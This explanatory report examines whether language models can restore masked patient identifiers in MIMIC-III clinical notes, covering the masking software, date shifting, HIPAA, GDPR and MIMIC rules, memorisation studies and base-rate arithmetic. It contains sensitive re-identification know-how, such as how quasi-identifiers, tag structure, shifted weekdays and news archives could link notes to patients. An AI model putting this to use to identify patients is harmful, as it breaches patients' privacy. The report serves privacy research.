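# Whether language models can restore redacted patient identifiers in de-identified clinical notes such as MIMIC-III

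## How clinical notes are de-identified and what the masking leaves in the text

Hospitals de-identify clinical notes before sharing them with researchers by masking names, dates, addresses and record numbers. Language models mostly cannot restore the masked names and record numbers, though they readily fill the gaps with plausible ones. A model can produce a patient's real name, other than by luck, only if that name appears elsewhere in the note, in the model's training data, or in an outside document it can access. Masking still leaves a risk, because the unmasked words can be enough to work out things about a patient, and occasionally who the patient is, even if none of the masked text is restored.

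### Clinical notes and the MIMIC-III collection

Clinical notes are the parts of a patient's record that staff write as prose, such as a nurse's end-of-shift summary, a radiologist's report on a scan, or the discharge summary of a hospital stay. They include details that the record's coded fields have no room for, such as who visited or how a fall happened. Notes, especially nursing notes, are hard to de-identify automatically because they are full of nonstandard abbreviations, misspellings and incomplete sentences.

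Much of the research on masked notes uses one collection, MIMIC-III (Medical Information Mart for Intensive Care). Its data come from the critical care units of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, which treated 38,597 adults over 49,785 hospital admissions between 2001 and 2012, and 7,870 newborns between 2001 and 2008 (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2016, *MIMIC-III, a freely accessible critical care database*). The collection contains 2,083,180 notes, according to MIMIC's *The noteevents table*. Access is free, but users need a credentialed account, must complete training in research on human subjects, and must sign an agreement that forbids any effort to identify patients (Johnson, Pollard and Mark, 2016, *MIMIC-III Clinical Database*).

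*Towards the Creation of a Large Corpus of Synthetically-Identified Clinical Notes* (2018) counts over 12.5 million masks among the text's nearly 500 million tokens (roughly, words and punctuation marks), or about six per note.

### How the software finds identifiers

The MIMIC-III notes were masked with a program that Neamatullah, Douglass and colleagues built for the previous edition, MIMIC-II, and described in *Automated de-identification of free-text medical records* (2008). The MIMIC team extended it as new data came in. The program looks for protected health information (PHI), the identifying details that US privacy rules list. It also looks for doctors' names, years standing alone, holidays and words for ethnicity, which the rules do not list. It finds them by looking words up in lists, matching patterns of characters and checking the neighbouring words, without machine learning.

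Names are the riskiest category and get the most elaborate treatment. The hospital's database attaches the patient's full name to each record, so the program can delete every exact match, along with names from the hospital's staff list. It then checks the remaining words against name lists from the US Census. It deletes any word that is only ever a name, but if the word is also ordinary English or a medical term, such as "Will", it does so only when the position suggests a name, for instance directly after a first name. The lists miss misspellings and the names of visiting relatives, so the program also removes uncommon words next to "Mr.", "daughter" or "name is". Finally, it scans the note again for every name it has found so far in that patient's record. This catches "Peter" in a Wednesday note if a nurse wrote "son Peter" on Monday.

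The program classifies numbers by their format and the words around them. It treats seven digits formatted like a phone number as a phone number unless a term such as "Tidal Volume" comes before them. It treats a number from 90 to 125 as an age if "yo" or "years old" appears next to it. To identify places, it relies on a list of local towns and hospitals.

Neamatullah and colleagues thought clinicians could not feasibly review every record, so people built an answer key and checked samples instead. Three clinicians independently marked the identifiers in 2,434 nursing notes from 163 patients, an early version of the de-identification program searched for any they had missed, and a fourth clinician settled disagreements. The finished program found 96.7% of the resulting 1,779 identifiers (a recall of 0.967), while a single clinician found 81% on average.

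The 0.967 figure is somewhat inflated because the team had tuned the program on the same notes. For a fairer test, fourteen reviewers searched the masked output of 1,836 new notes, with a cash incentive for whoever found the most missed identifiers. They found 27 per 100,000 words. Nobody had counted how many identifiers those notes originally contained, so the team assumed a density of 474 per 100,000 words, taken from the marked notes, and estimated recall at 0.943. None of the missed full names or surnames belonged to a patient.

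The de-identification program relies heavily on lists of local patients, staff, nearby towns and hospitals. When the team removed these lists, recall on the marked notes fell to 0.834. Most of the decline was in place names, where recall dropped from 0.97 to 0.37, partly because staff often write a hospital's name as initials. Neamatullah and colleagues judged that the program was probably not good enough for the notes to be published openly, and the MIMIC team released them only under signed agreements.

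The program's precision was 0.749, so about one in four of the terms it flagged was not an identifier. Examples include "hass", a misspelling of "has", and MAE, shorthand for "moving all extremities". Lehman, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *Does BERT Pretrained on Clinical Notes Reveal Sensitive Data?*, found the same problem in MIMIC-III. Of the notes they studied, 17,044 contained a genuine mention of the patient's first name, while the tag for a known first name wrongly covered an ordinary word 29,739 times. Any name that a model puts in place of an ordinary word is wrong. Lehman and colleagues also found that the notes mention the first or last name of only 27,906 of the 46,520 patients, so the other 40 percent have no masked patient name to restore.

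### One note, before and after

Here is an invented note of the kind a nurse might write. "S/p CABG" means that the patient has had a heart bypass operation.

```
Alice Thornbury is a 72 yo retired piano teacher from Quincy,
s/p CABG 1996. Transferred from Eastbrook Hospital on 3/9/2004
after a fall on ice outside the church where she plays the organ.
Daughter Ruth at bedside. Dr. Feldman aware.
Mrs. Thornbury discharged home 3/15/2004.
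```

In the style of MIMIC-III, the masked version would look like this:

```
[**Known firstname 812**] [**Known lastname 4127**] is a 72 yo
retired piano teacher from [**Location 2203**], s/p CABG [**2143**].
Transferred from [**Hospital 318**] on [**2151-2-23**] after a fall
on ice outside the church where she plays the organ.
Daughter [**Name (NI) 905**] at bedside.
Dr. [**Last Name (STitle) 1176**] aware.
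Mrs. [**Known lastname 4127**] discharged home [**2151-3-1**].
```

A bracketed tag gives the reader more information than a blank would, most obviously the type of string it replaces. *De-Identification of Free-Text Medical Records* (Neamatullah, 2006), the software manual, lists dozens of tags, many of which record the rule that caught the string. For example, `STitle` means that a title such as "Dr." stood beside the name, and `NI` means that a word like "mother" or "husband" did. So a reader can usually tell the patient from the doctor and the doctor from the family. There are separate tags for wards, companies, countries, pager numbers and holidays. A holiday tag in a note dated late December leaves only a few candidates, and Christmas is an easy guess.

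The numbers inside the tags are harder to interpret. They may well link mentions of the same person, but a user has to work out the rule. In the example, 4127 appears twice, apparently for the same woman. The masking software had a module that mapped each identifier to its replacement, but Neamatullah and colleagues left it out of the public release. *Towards the Creation of a Large Corpus of Synthetically-Identified Clinical Notes* put new names into the tags without tracking which tags belonged to the same person. It left that for later because it would require reverse engineering the software's naming conventions.

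Dates reveal the most. The program adds a random number of days to every date, using the same number throughout one patient's record, and the new dates fall between 2100 and 2200. Mrs. Thornbury's hospital stay still lasts six days, and her bypass is still eight years in the past. According to MIMIC's documentation, the shift also preserves the time of day, the day of the week and the season. It removes the year, the day of the month and any overlap between patients. Two people who both appear in intensive care on 1 January 2150 were not there at the same time.

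Shifted dates keep the weekday and season of the true ones. Tuesday, 9 March 2004, for example, could become 23 February 2151, which is also a Tuesday in late winter. Someone who saw the shifted date and knew only that the collection spans 2001 to 2012 would have about 150 possible dates to consider, roughly thirteen Tuesdays in each of twelve winters. That is too many for a reliable guess but few enough to check against a newspaper archive. All of a patient's dates are shifted by the same offset, so anyone who learns one true date can calculate the others. According to the release notes, since version 1.4 of MIMIC-III this offset has applied to dates in both the notes and the database tables.

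MIMIC-III notes keep a patient's age if the patient is under 90. For patients 90 or older, the note shows only a tag for the oldest age group, and the database gives their age as over 300.

### What no mask covers

A direct identifier, such as a full name or a record number, points to one person by itself, while a quasi-identifier does so only in combination with others. The masked note still contains many quasi-identifiers. It describes a 72-year-old woman, a retired piano teacher who plays the organ in church, who had a bypass eight years before she fell on the ice. Members of her congregation could easily identify her from these details.

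Details that remain after masking can still help identify a patient. Neamatullah and colleagues (2008) gave the example of a patient whose trailer a tornado blew away the night before Christmas. A sentence describing this need not contain any listed identifier, yet a news search could lead from it to the patient. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Paradox of De-identification*, give an example with weaker clues, a note with the birth date and ZIP code masked in which the patient is pregnant and loves dressage. A reader can infer that the patient is an adult woman and, with much less certainty, that she lives in a well-off neighbourhood. A detail like the dressage only makes some identities more likely than others, but language models are good at this kind of inference, and a long note contains many such details.

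Ford, Pillinger and colleagues (2025), in *What is the patient re-identification risk from using de-identified clinical free text*, use "re-identification" only for working out whom a record belongs to, not for a single name that the masking missed. With language models, there are four events to distinguish, and Mrs. Thornbury's note can illustrate them all. A model has restored an identifier if it writes "Thornbury" in the surname gap and someone who holds the original can show that this was more than a lucky guess. If it writes "Johnson", it has invented an identifier. If the masking program had overlooked "Ruth", that name would be a missed identifier. Re-identification occurs if a member of the congregation recognises the organist from the note, even with every mask still in place.

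### Surrogates, MIMIC-IV and the original text

A hospital can replace an identifier with a surrogate, a realistic but false value, instead of leaving a visible gap, so that Alice Thornbury becomes Joan Mercer. *TIDE 2.0* (2026) traces the practice to Scrub, a program from 1996, and contrasts it with MIMIC's brackets. Surrogates must be consistent, as shifted dates must, because nobody could follow a patient from note to note if every mention had a new random name. *SHIELD* (2026), a set of real notes with false identifiers, shifts all of a patient's dates by the same amount, as MIMIC does, but by only 3 to 90 days, so the year often stays the same.

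Researchers who want natural-looking text often fill MIMIC-III's placeholders with surrogates, which readers can mistake for real identifiers. Aghakasiri, Zambare and colleagues (2025), in *Not What the Doctor Ordered*, used a software library that generates fake data to match each tag. *Robust Privacy Amidst Innovation with Large Language Models Through a Critical Assessment* (2024) combined 300 first names with 300 last names. Lehman and colleagues sampled names from US government lists. A patient's name in a MIMIC-III note is therefore probably made up, and a model that recovers a made-up name has not recovered the patient's real one.

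The later MIMIC-IV notes give a model less information about what was masked. Johnson, Pollard and colleagues (2023) released 331,794 discharge summaries and 2,321,355 radiology reports from the same hospital in *MIMIC-IV-Note*. They masked any text that either a rule-based system or a neural network flagged. Earlier work had put the recall of this approach at 99.9 percent for radiology reports, and a manual review of discharge summaries found no identifiers. Three underscores replaced every masked string, so part of the example would read `Transferred from ___ on ___ after a fall on ice`. This removes the type of string, the numbering and the interval between dates, though the surrounding grammar still shows that the second gap held a date.

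Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues (2023) explain in *MIMIC-IV, a freely accessible electronic health record dataset* that the team also removed the Social History and Discharge Instructions sections from the discharge summaries, because they carried a higher risk of re-identification and had little medical use. A detail such as a patient teaching piano would often appear in Social History. MIMIC-IV discloses more than MIMIC-III about when a patient was treated. Its database tables give the true period of care to within about three years, so that researchers can allow for changes in medical practice.

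The original text still exists. Johnson and colleagues describe how the MIMIC-IV data move from a secure warehouse at the hospital to secure servers at MIT, where the masking takes place. Users of the released notes cannot access either. If a model fills a gap in a real MIMIC note with "Thornbury", almost nobody outside those two institutions can check whether the name is right.

### How a language model fills a gap

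A language model assigns probabilities to text, which it processes as tokens (words or fragments of words). During training, the model takes in a passage and computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The training program then adjusts the model's weights, which are its internal numbers, to make the token that did come next a little more probable. After enough repetitions, the weights reflect grammar, common patterns in medical prose and many facts. Sometimes the model can also reproduce particular passages from its training data, which researchers call memorisation.

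Chatbots mostly learn in this left-to-right way. BERT, an older and smaller model that medical researchers still use widely, learns by predicting hidden tokens in a passage from the words on both sides. Researchers call this masked language modelling, which is easily confused with the masking of identifiers in clinical notes. During training, the program can check each prediction against the hidden word, but the MIMIC-III files don't contain the identifiers that the placeholders replaced.

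Infilling means predicting the missing text in a gap from the words around it. If L is the text before the gap and R the text after it, the model in effect ranks candidate strings w by the probability P(w | L, R). A chatbot can do much the same when a user pastes in a masked note and asks for the complete version. A left-to-right model predicts a name of several tokens one token at a time and multiplies their probabilities. For "Mrs. Thornbury", it multiplies the probability of "Thorn" after "Mrs.", which may be low, by the probability of "bury" after "Mrs. Thorn". Rare surnames therefore tend to rank far below common ones.

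The model's ranking of possible names does not depend on the patient's real details unless they appeared in its training data or the prompt supplies them. For the gap after "Daughter", the ranking reflects which women's names are common in the training text, adjusted for what the note reveals about age, place and period. Ruth is common enough that a model might well pick it without having been trained on the unmasked note, and the completed sentence would look the same as if it had.

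## What privacy rules require before notes may be shared

Before a US hospital shares its notes freely, it has to decide whether they count as de-identified under the Privacy Rule, the federal regulation that implements the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA). The rule binds "covered entities" (health plans, clearinghouses, and healthcare providers that handle transactions such as billing electronically) and the contractors who process patient data for them. They may use protected health information only in the ways the rule permits. These limits do not apply to information that does not identify anyone, provided the hospital has no reasonable basis to believe that anyone could use it to identify a patient.

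Hospitals can meet this standard in two ways, both set out in the regulation (eCFR, *Other requirements relating to uses and disclosures of protected health information*). Under Safe Harbor, the hospital removes 18 kinds of identifier and must not know of any way to identify the patient from what remains. Under Expert Determination, a specialist concludes that the remaining risk of identification is very small. HHS, the US health department, acknowledges in its guidance that some risk remains even when a hospital applies either method properly.

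Whether notes count as de-identified can affect whether patients must consent to their use. Johnson and colleagues report that the ethics boards of the hospital and of MIT waived patients' consent for MIMIC-III partly because the team had de-identified all the protected information.

### Safe Harbor

The 18 kinds of identifier are names; places smaller than a state; dates; telephone, fax, social security, medical record, health plan, account and licence numbers; vehicle and device identifiers; email, web and internet protocol addresses; biometric identifiers such as fingerprints; full-face photographs; and any other unique number, characteristic or code. Parts of identifiers also count, so according to HHS, a data set with patients' initials or the last four digits of their social security numbers does not qualify.

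The hospital may keep part of some details. It may keep the year of an admission but not the month or day. It may keep ages up to 89 but must group higher ones as "90 or older" and change any year that would reveal such an age. For example, if a patient born in 1910 received care in 2010, the birth year becomes "on or before 1920". The hospital may keep the first three digits of a ZIP code if more than 20,000 people live in the area they cover. Otherwise it must replace them with 000. In the 2000 census, 17 three-digit areas had 20,000 people or fewer.

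These identifiers must be removed only if they belong to the patient or to the patient's relatives, employers or household members. HHS confirms that a hospital does not have to remove the names of its doctors and other staff. Here is how the rule applies to the invented note about Mrs. Thornbury.

| In the original note | Under Safe Harbor |
|---|---|
| Alice Thornbury | Remove: the patient's name |
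| Daughter Ruth | Remove: a relative's name |
| Dr. Feldman | May stay |
| 72 yo | May stay |
| Quincy | Remove: smaller than a state |
| CABG 1996 | May stay: a year alone |
| 3/9/2004 | Cut to 2004 |
| Eastbrook Hospital | Unclear: hospital names are not on the list, but one can give away a town |
| Retired piano teacher, church organist | May stay, unless the hospital knows that this would identify her |

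MIMIC-III is stricter than Safe Harbor on doctors' names and lone years, since its software masks both. A note fails Safe Harbor if the software misses "Ruth", but it still passes if the software misses "Feldman", unless the hospital knows that the doctor's name would lead to the patient. A count of missed names that combines doctors with patients therefore overstates the legal failures. Similarly, a model that correctly fills in "Feldman" has restored an identifier that Safe Harbor does not protect.

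Safe Harbor allows no margin of error. HHS requires hospitals to remove a listed identifier wherever it appears, whether in a database field or in the middle of a sentence, if it is recognisable as one. Software that finds 94 to 97 percent of identifiers, as the MIMIC program did in its tests, cannot guarantee on its own that all of them are removed.

MIMIC's shifted dates also fit awkwardly under Safe Harbor and seem to belong more naturally under Expert Determination. For Safe Harbor, HHS rules out any date information more specific than the year of an event, yet the shifted dates keep the true weekday and season. HHS discusses replacing true values with nearby false ones as a technique for Expert Determination. However, Johnson and colleagues describe the collection as de-identified to HIPAA standards, and one can argue that a date in 2151 contains no part of the true one.

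### What the hospital knows

The last condition of Safe Harbor is that the hospital has no "actual knowledge", which HHS defines as clear and direct knowledge, that someone could identify the patient from what remains. One of HHS's examples is a record that gives the patient's occupation as former president of the state university. Another is a woman who gave birth to an unusually large number of children at once, if the hospital knows that the press covered the birth. The patient whose trailer blew away in a tornado would be a similar case, but only if the hospital knew about the news reports.

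A hospital may rely on Safe Harbor even if it has read studies in which researchers re-identified health data, because HHS does not expect it to presume that every recipient has such skills. It can no longer do so if someone tells it that the intended recipient has a table or an algorithm that can identify the patients. By the same reasoning, a hospital that has only read about language models inferring identities could still use Safe Harbor. Jiang and colleagues, whose attack on masked notes had a success rate of at most 0.34 percent, object that Safe Harbor's 18 categories of identifiers have become a substitute for anonymity that gets worse as the technology improves.

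HHS warns in its guidance that free-text passages about a patient's history or lifestyle may provide enough context to identify the patient, and it relies on the actual-knowledge condition to cover them. It gives the example of an intake note in which the words "Newark, NJ" stand alone. The hospital may leave them in because nobody can tell whether they refer to the patient's home, a previous clinic or the site of a car accident. A language model given the rest of the record might well be able to tell, but the hospital is not required to test this.

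### Expert Determination and its thresholds

Under Expert Determination, an expert must find that the risk is "very small" that an anticipated recipient could identify a patient, using the data alone or with other reasonably available information, and must document the analysis. HHS does not require the expert to have a particular degree or certificate, but if it investigates, it looks at the expert's training and experience.

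Experts usually start from what an attacker would need to link a record to a name. The record must be distinctive, another source must list names alongside the same details, and the attacker must have a way to match the two. HHS cites estimates that year of birth, sex and three-digit ZIP code single out about 0.04 percent of US residents, while full date of birth, sex and five-digit ZIP code single out more than half. HHS also notes that the voter register, one possible source of names, was free in North Carolina but cost over $15,000 in Wisconsin, so the same data might be riskier in North Carolina.

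No US regulation fixes a number for "very small". Experts often use k-anonymity, a standard under which every record must match at least k people on the details an attacker could plausibly know. An attacker who finds the right group and picks one person at random then succeeds with probability 1/k, which is 0.5 for k = 2 and about 0.09 for k = 11. HHS declines to set a general value for k, but the European Medicines Agency and Health Canada both use 0.09 as the threshold for this probability when drug companies publish clinical trial reports. The US agency that runs Medicare similarly bars researchers from publishing tables that show a count of between 1 and 10 patients.

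These thresholds are harder to apply to notes than to tables. In a table, the expert can list the columns an attacker might know, such as age, sex and region, and count how many people share each combination. A note has no fixed columns, so for Mrs. Thornbury the expert would have to decide whether an attacker might know about the piano lessons, the organ or the ice outside the church, and then estimate how many 72-year-old women match those details. The accuracy of a figure of 0.09 for a collection of notes therefore depends on the expert's guess about which details matter.

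Some experts put a time limit on their de-identification certificates because computing power and the supply of outside data change. When a certificate lapses, the hospital needs a new assessment for future releases, but HHS does not consider copies already in circulation insufficiently protected just because the certificate has lapsed. An assessment made before capable language models existed could therefore still cover notes that researchers hold today.

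### When someone re-identifies a record

If a hospital identifies the patient in a de-identified record, the record becomes protected health information again, and the Privacy Rule applies to it. The hospital may prepare for this by giving each record a code that leads back to the patient. The regulation forbids the hospital to derive the code from information about the patient or to reveal how the code works. HHS treats sharing such a code as a disclosure of protected health information.

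The Privacy Rule does not restrict what anyone does with de-identified information, and it does not require the hospital to make recipients sign anything. A software company or independent researcher that is neither a covered entity nor a contractor of one therefore does not break the rule by identifying a patient from a de-identified note. Other laws may apply, but a contract is often the main obstacle to re-identification.

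The regulation requires a contract for sharing a "limited data set", a version of the records that omits names, street addresses and most other direct identifiers but keeps full dates, towns and ZIP codes. This data is still protected health information, and recipients must promise not to identify or contact the patients. Hospitals may ask for similar promises when they share fully de-identified data, as the MIMIC team does.

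### The MIMIC agreement and online language models

MIMIC users sign the Credentialed Health Data Use Agreement of PhysioNet, the online repository that distributes the collection. It bans them from identifying "any individual or institution" in the data, which is broader than HIPAA's list because it includes doctors and other hospitals. Users also promise not to share access with anyone else and to use the data only for lawful scientific research. A user who finds information that might identify someone must promptly email its location to PhysioNet. The matching licence is a contract between the user and MIT's Laboratory for Computational Physiology. Either side can end it, but the user's duties towards the data continue afterwards.

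The ban on sharing covers most chatbots, since a note pasted into one goes to the company that runs it. PhysioNet's *Responsible use of MIMIC data with online services like GPT* (2023) told users not to send the data to ChatGPT or through the interfaces of companies like OpenAI. It suggested Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service instead, provided that users opted out of human review.

The current notice, PhysioNet's *Use of MIMIC Data with Large Language Models and Online Services* (2025), is more cautious. It repeats the ban and strongly recommends models that researchers run on their own machines. Researchers may use a cloud service only if they verify that it does not keep the data, train models on it or let employees read it. PhysioNet warns that a promise of "zero data retention" may not be enough, because a service can still log or cache text internally. PhysioNet no longer recommends any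 provider.

PhysioNet's *Guidelines for creating datasets and models from MIMIC* (2024) asks researchers to treat any model trained on the notes as sensitive and to share it only through PhysioNet, under the same agreement as the notes.

### Why outsiders cannot run the obvious test

MIMIC users can do little to test directly whether a model can restore identifiers. A direct test would involve giving the model real notes, asking for the missing names and checking the answers. Asking a model to complete a note may be acceptable if the aim is to study the model, but asking it for the patient's true name looks like an attempt to identify someone, and looking up the answer in obituaries or old newspapers plainly is one. Users also don't have the original text to check against.

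Researchers have found two ways around this, each with a drawback. Some, including Lehman and colleagues, fill the gaps with false names and test whether a model can recover them, but this doesn't measure the recovery of real names. Others work inside a hospital that holds the original notes. Jiang and colleagues had approval from their own ethics board to use 222,949 identified notes at NYU Langone, a New York hospital. They have published their code but cannot release the notes, even in masked form, so outsiders cannot repeat the experiment on the same data.

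Even if models could restore some real names from MIMIC, the research literature would probably contain few confirmed cases, because people who follow the MIMIC agreement don't try to name patients and people who break it have good reason not to publish. A shortage of published cases would therefore be weak evidence that models can't restore names.

### The European test

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), data are anonymous only if nobody can identify the person, directly or indirectly, by means "reasonably likely to be used", taking into account cost, time and the available technology. The GDPR has no list of identifiers whose removal would make data anonymous. It protects any living person, so it covers Dr. Feldman as well as the patient.

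Ford and colleagues explain that de-identification in the EU and the UK generally amounts to pseudonymisation, which removes direct identifiers but leaves a dated sequence of clinical events that may be unique to one patient. Most masked notes are therefore still personal data, and privacy law still applies to them. If a hospital in Boston and a hospital in Paris masked the same note in the same way, only the Boston hospital could treat it as exempt from its country's main privacy law.

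Much depends on who has to be able to identify the person. The hospital nearly always can, because it has the originals, while a researcher abroad may have no realistic way to do so. The EU's highest court dealt with this question in *EDPS v SRB*, a banking case decided on 4 September 2025. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), an EU agency for failing banks, had collected comments from former shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular Español and passed some of them, pseudonymised, to the consulting firm Deloitte. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) objected that the agency had not told the commenters about this.

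According to the Court of Justice of the EU's press release *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025), pseudonymised data are not personal data in every case and for every person. If the pseudonyms effectively prevent a recipient from identifying anyone, the data might not be personal data for that recipient. But the EU agency in the case could not rely on this, because its duty to inform people arose when it collected their comments, and it already knew who they were. The Court set aside a lower court's ruling in the agency's favour and sent the case back. The case concerned a separate regulation for EU institutions, but that regulation defines personal data in the same words as the GDPR, so the ruling also matters for companies and hospitals, as Baker Botts' *CJEU Clarifies Requirements and Definition of Pseudonymisation* points out.

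If the ruling were applied to clinical notes, a hospital would have to treat its masked notes as personal data and tell patients who will receive them, while a researcher who cannot identify anyone may be outside the law. The researcher's position would depend on the tools available. If language models became able to link masked notes to people easily, they would be a means reasonably likely to be used, and the same files could become personal data for the researcher even though their text had not changed.

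### The proposal to change the EU definition

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed writing this relative view into the GDPR as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments. Under the proposal, information would not be personal data for one organisation merely because another could identify the person. The Commission also wanted the power to specify when pseudonymised data stop being personal data.

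The EU's data protection authorities opposed both ideas. In a joint opinion reported by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, they argued that a definition should state what personal data is "instead of what it is not", and that the Commission should not decide the law's reach in this way. Member states were also reluctant, to varying degrees. In comments from March 2026 in the Council of the EU's *Digital omnibus on GDPR/P2B* (2026), Austria welcomed the decision to keep the existing definition, while Sweden wanted to continue discussing a new one.

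The member states agreed their common position on 21 October 2026, the date of the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). According to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, they kept the existing definition of personal data and added an amendment on pseudonymisation. A draft from June moved the relative view to a recital, an explanatory paragraph without binding force, under which an organisation should consider its own "actual technical, organisational and legal capabilities". Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) welcomed that wording but criticised its removal from the binding text. Negotiations with the European Parliament could not begin because the Parliament still had no position of its own in late October, so the 2025 ruling remains the best guide to how the definition works.

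### Models as personal data, and the UK

A model trained on unmasked notes may itself contain personal data. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, concluded in its Opinion 28/2024 of December 2024 that trained models are not always anonymous. A model counts as anonymous only if there is an insignificant likelihood that someone, using means reasonably likely to be used, could extract personal data about the people in its training set or obtain such data through ordinary prompts. Authorities decide case by case and expect developers to have documents that support a claim of anonymity. A hospital that wants to publish such a model therefore needs evidence of how much it has memorised, which the hospital can get only by attacking the model.

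The UK kept the GDPR's approach after leaving the EU, so masked notes generally remain personal data there too. Ford and colleagues note that hospitals in England must also follow the common law on confidentiality and separate statutes on health records. Unlike HIPAA, the UK's Data Protection Act 2018 applies to outsiders who re-identify a record. Anyone who does so knowingly or recklessly, without the consent of the organisation responsible for the data, commits an offence. People who test whether de-identification works have a defence if they reasonably believe the test is in the public interest, intend no harm, and report the result to the regulator or the responsible organisation, within 72 hours where feasible.

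## Where a restored identifier could come from, and how to tell it from a guess

A correct name in a model's output doesn't show where the name came from. Suppose a researcher with permission to test a model gives it Mrs. Thornbury's masked note, and the model writes "Thornbury" in the surname gap. The model may have trained on the original note, inferred the name from clues in the masked text, or copied it from an obituary or from another note where the masking program missed it. It may also have guessed a plausible surname that happened to be right.

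### Five possible sources

Language models can memorise a string that appears in a single sentence of their training data. In *The Secret Sharer*, Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018) added one sentence containing a social security number to a collection of financial news and trained a small model on the result. When they typed the start of the sentence and the first three digits, the model completed the number. *Analyzing Leakage of Personally Identifiable Information in Language Models* (2023) defines a formal game for this kind of attack on masked text. A referee picks a sentence from the training data and masks one identifier in it. The attacker gets the trained model and the words on both sides of the gap, and the score is the probability of naming the exact string. The game applies to a MIMIC-III note only if the model was trained on the original notes instead of the masked ones. A public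 chatbot therefore can't have memorised the identifiers from the notes unless the originals have leaked, but a model that the hospital trained on its own records could have.

A model can also infer an identifier from clues in the surrounding text. If the masking program had missed an email address beginning "athornbury", a model could copy the surname from it. Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, found that most apparent recoveries of email addresses and phone numbers work like this. They tested models trained on a public web collection, in 32 languages, and measured how much of each target string already appeared in the prompt. The average overlap was 85 percent for phone numbers that the largest model reproduced, against 18 percent for those it got wrong. Many of the successes came from prompts containing a fax number that differed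 by only a digit or two. In MIMIC-III, clues this strong remain only where the masking program made a mistake, though weaker ones, such as the patient's sex and age, are left in deliberately.

An outside document helps only if it names the patient and shares enough unmasked details with the note to be matched to it. The model also needs access to the document through its training data, a search tool or the prompt. For example, an obituary that describes Alice Thornbury as a piano teacher and church organist would be enough for a note that mentions both occupations. MIMIC's shifted dates make the match harder, because a date of death in the record won't match the one in the obituary.

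A name that the program missed in one note can help a model restore the redacted name in another, if the model sees both notes and can tell that they concern the same patient. Such misses should be rare for patients' own names in MIMIC-III, since the program deletes every exact match. A surviving copy would probably be a misspelling such as "Thornbery", which a model could easily correct.

Invention needs none of these conditions. A model can always fill the gap with a surname that is common in its training text.

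### The independence argument

Without a source for the name, a model can do no better than the context allows. To state this precisely, let X be the patient's true surname, N the masked note, and Y the surname that the model writes. Then

```
P(X = x | N, Y = y) = P(X = x | N)
```

The equation means that someone who has read the note and knows how common each surname is should not change their mind about the patient's name after seeing the model's answer. In statistical terms, the name X and the answer Y are conditionally independent given the note N. This holds if the model computes Y only from the note, its training data, any documents it can consult and random chance, and if nothing besides the note adds information about this patient's name. The context is a poor guide to the name only if the masking also removed the name from the note.

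Y can then be right no more often than the best guess from the context, which is the surname with the highest P(X = x | N). If that probability is 1 percent, the model will be right at most 1 percent of the time. *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?* (Jayaraman and Evans, 2022) uses the same formula for imputation, a term taken from the practice of filling in missing survey answers.

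The premises may not fully hold for MIMIC-III. The masking removed nearly all patients' names, but the tags that replaced them might carry some information. The number in a tag such as `[**Known lastname 4127**]` would be a clue if the software had calculated it from the name. Outsiders cannot easily rule this out because the module that assigned the replacements has not been released. The unmasked words also depend on who the patient is, which matters more for linking whole notes to people than for filling in a surname. The equation allows for this, since it compares the model's answer with everything the note reveals.

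The assumption that a model has no access to the identifiers in other materials is safest for the original notes and weakest for public documents. Models train on vast amounts of web text, which may well include obituaries of MIMIC patients, and many chatbots can search the web. Some models may also have trained on copies of MIMIC-III with fake identifiers in place of the redacted ones, but a surname memorised from one of these copies would not be the patient's.

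The argument also fails if a researcher who knows the true name keeps rephrasing the prompt until "Thornbury" appears, or picks the best of twenty completions. The reported output then depends on the true name through the researcher's choices.

The argument also holds only if the reader knows the relevant statistics as well as the model does. Jayaraman and Evans varied how much data an attacker had when predicting which patients in a set of Texas hospital records were Hispanic. With 5,000 similar records, imputation was right for 62 percent of the 100 patients it ranked as most likely to be Hispanic, and an attack that inspected the inside of a trained model was right for 64 percent. With 50 records, the figures were 24 and 50 percent, because the model contained statistics that the attacker lacked. The model's advantage is small for surnames, since the Census Bureau publishes their frequencies.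 It could be larger for details such as which hospitals usually transfer heart patients to Boston.

### How many hits luck produces

Smith is the commonest surname in the United States. According to *How Common Is the Last Name Smith?*, which draws on the Census Bureau's tables, 793 in every 100,000 people had it in 2020. A model that always answers "Smith" would therefore be expected to get about 8 of 1,000 masked surnames right:

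```
1,000 × 0.00793 ≈ 8
```

The 2010 share, which is closer to the time of the MIMIC-III admissions, also gives about 8 hits. If the surnames belong to 1,000 different patients, the number of hits will fall between 3 and 13 about 95 percent of the time. With only 100 patients, the chance of at least one hit is still 55 percent. The same answer would be right for more than 200 of the 27,906 patients whose names appear in the MIMIC-III notes, assuming that each has a masked surname and that their surnames resemble those of the country as a whole.

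Repeated mentions make the count less reliable. If 1,000 gaps come from 100 patients with ten mentions each, the expected number of hits is still 8, but there is a 45 percent chance of none. A single patient named Smith would produce ten hits, so a sound test counts patients rather than mentions.

A model allowed several guesses is more likely to include the right surname. The counts in the U.S. Census Bureau's *Frequently Occurring Surnames from the 2010 Census* imply that five guesses, Smith, Johnson, Williams, Brown and Jones, would include the right one about 30 times in 1,000. Clues to a patient's ethnicity also help. The Bureau's *List of Top 15 Last Names in the United States* (2026) reports that the ten most common surnames among Hispanic people cover 14.2 percent of that group, while the ten most common among white people cover only 4.4 percent of theirs. MIMIC's program masks words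 for ethnicity, but a note may still mention an interpreter for Vietnamese, which would make "Nguyen" a much better guess than "Smith". Figures in *Demographic Aspects of Surnames from Census 2000*, by Word, Coleman and colleagues, imply that about 3 percent of Asian and Pacific Islander Americans had that name, and the share among Vietnamese Americans must be higher.

A model is very unlikely to guess a rare name by chance. In the same 2000 data, about one person in ten had a surname shared by fewer than 100 people, so each of those surnames belonged to fewer than 1 in 2.7 million people.

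### How far to believe a single hit

Bayes' rule gives the probability that a correct answer came from a real source. It starts with the odds before the test and multiplies them by a likelihood ratio:

```
odds after the hit = odds before × P(hit | source) / P(hit | no source)
```

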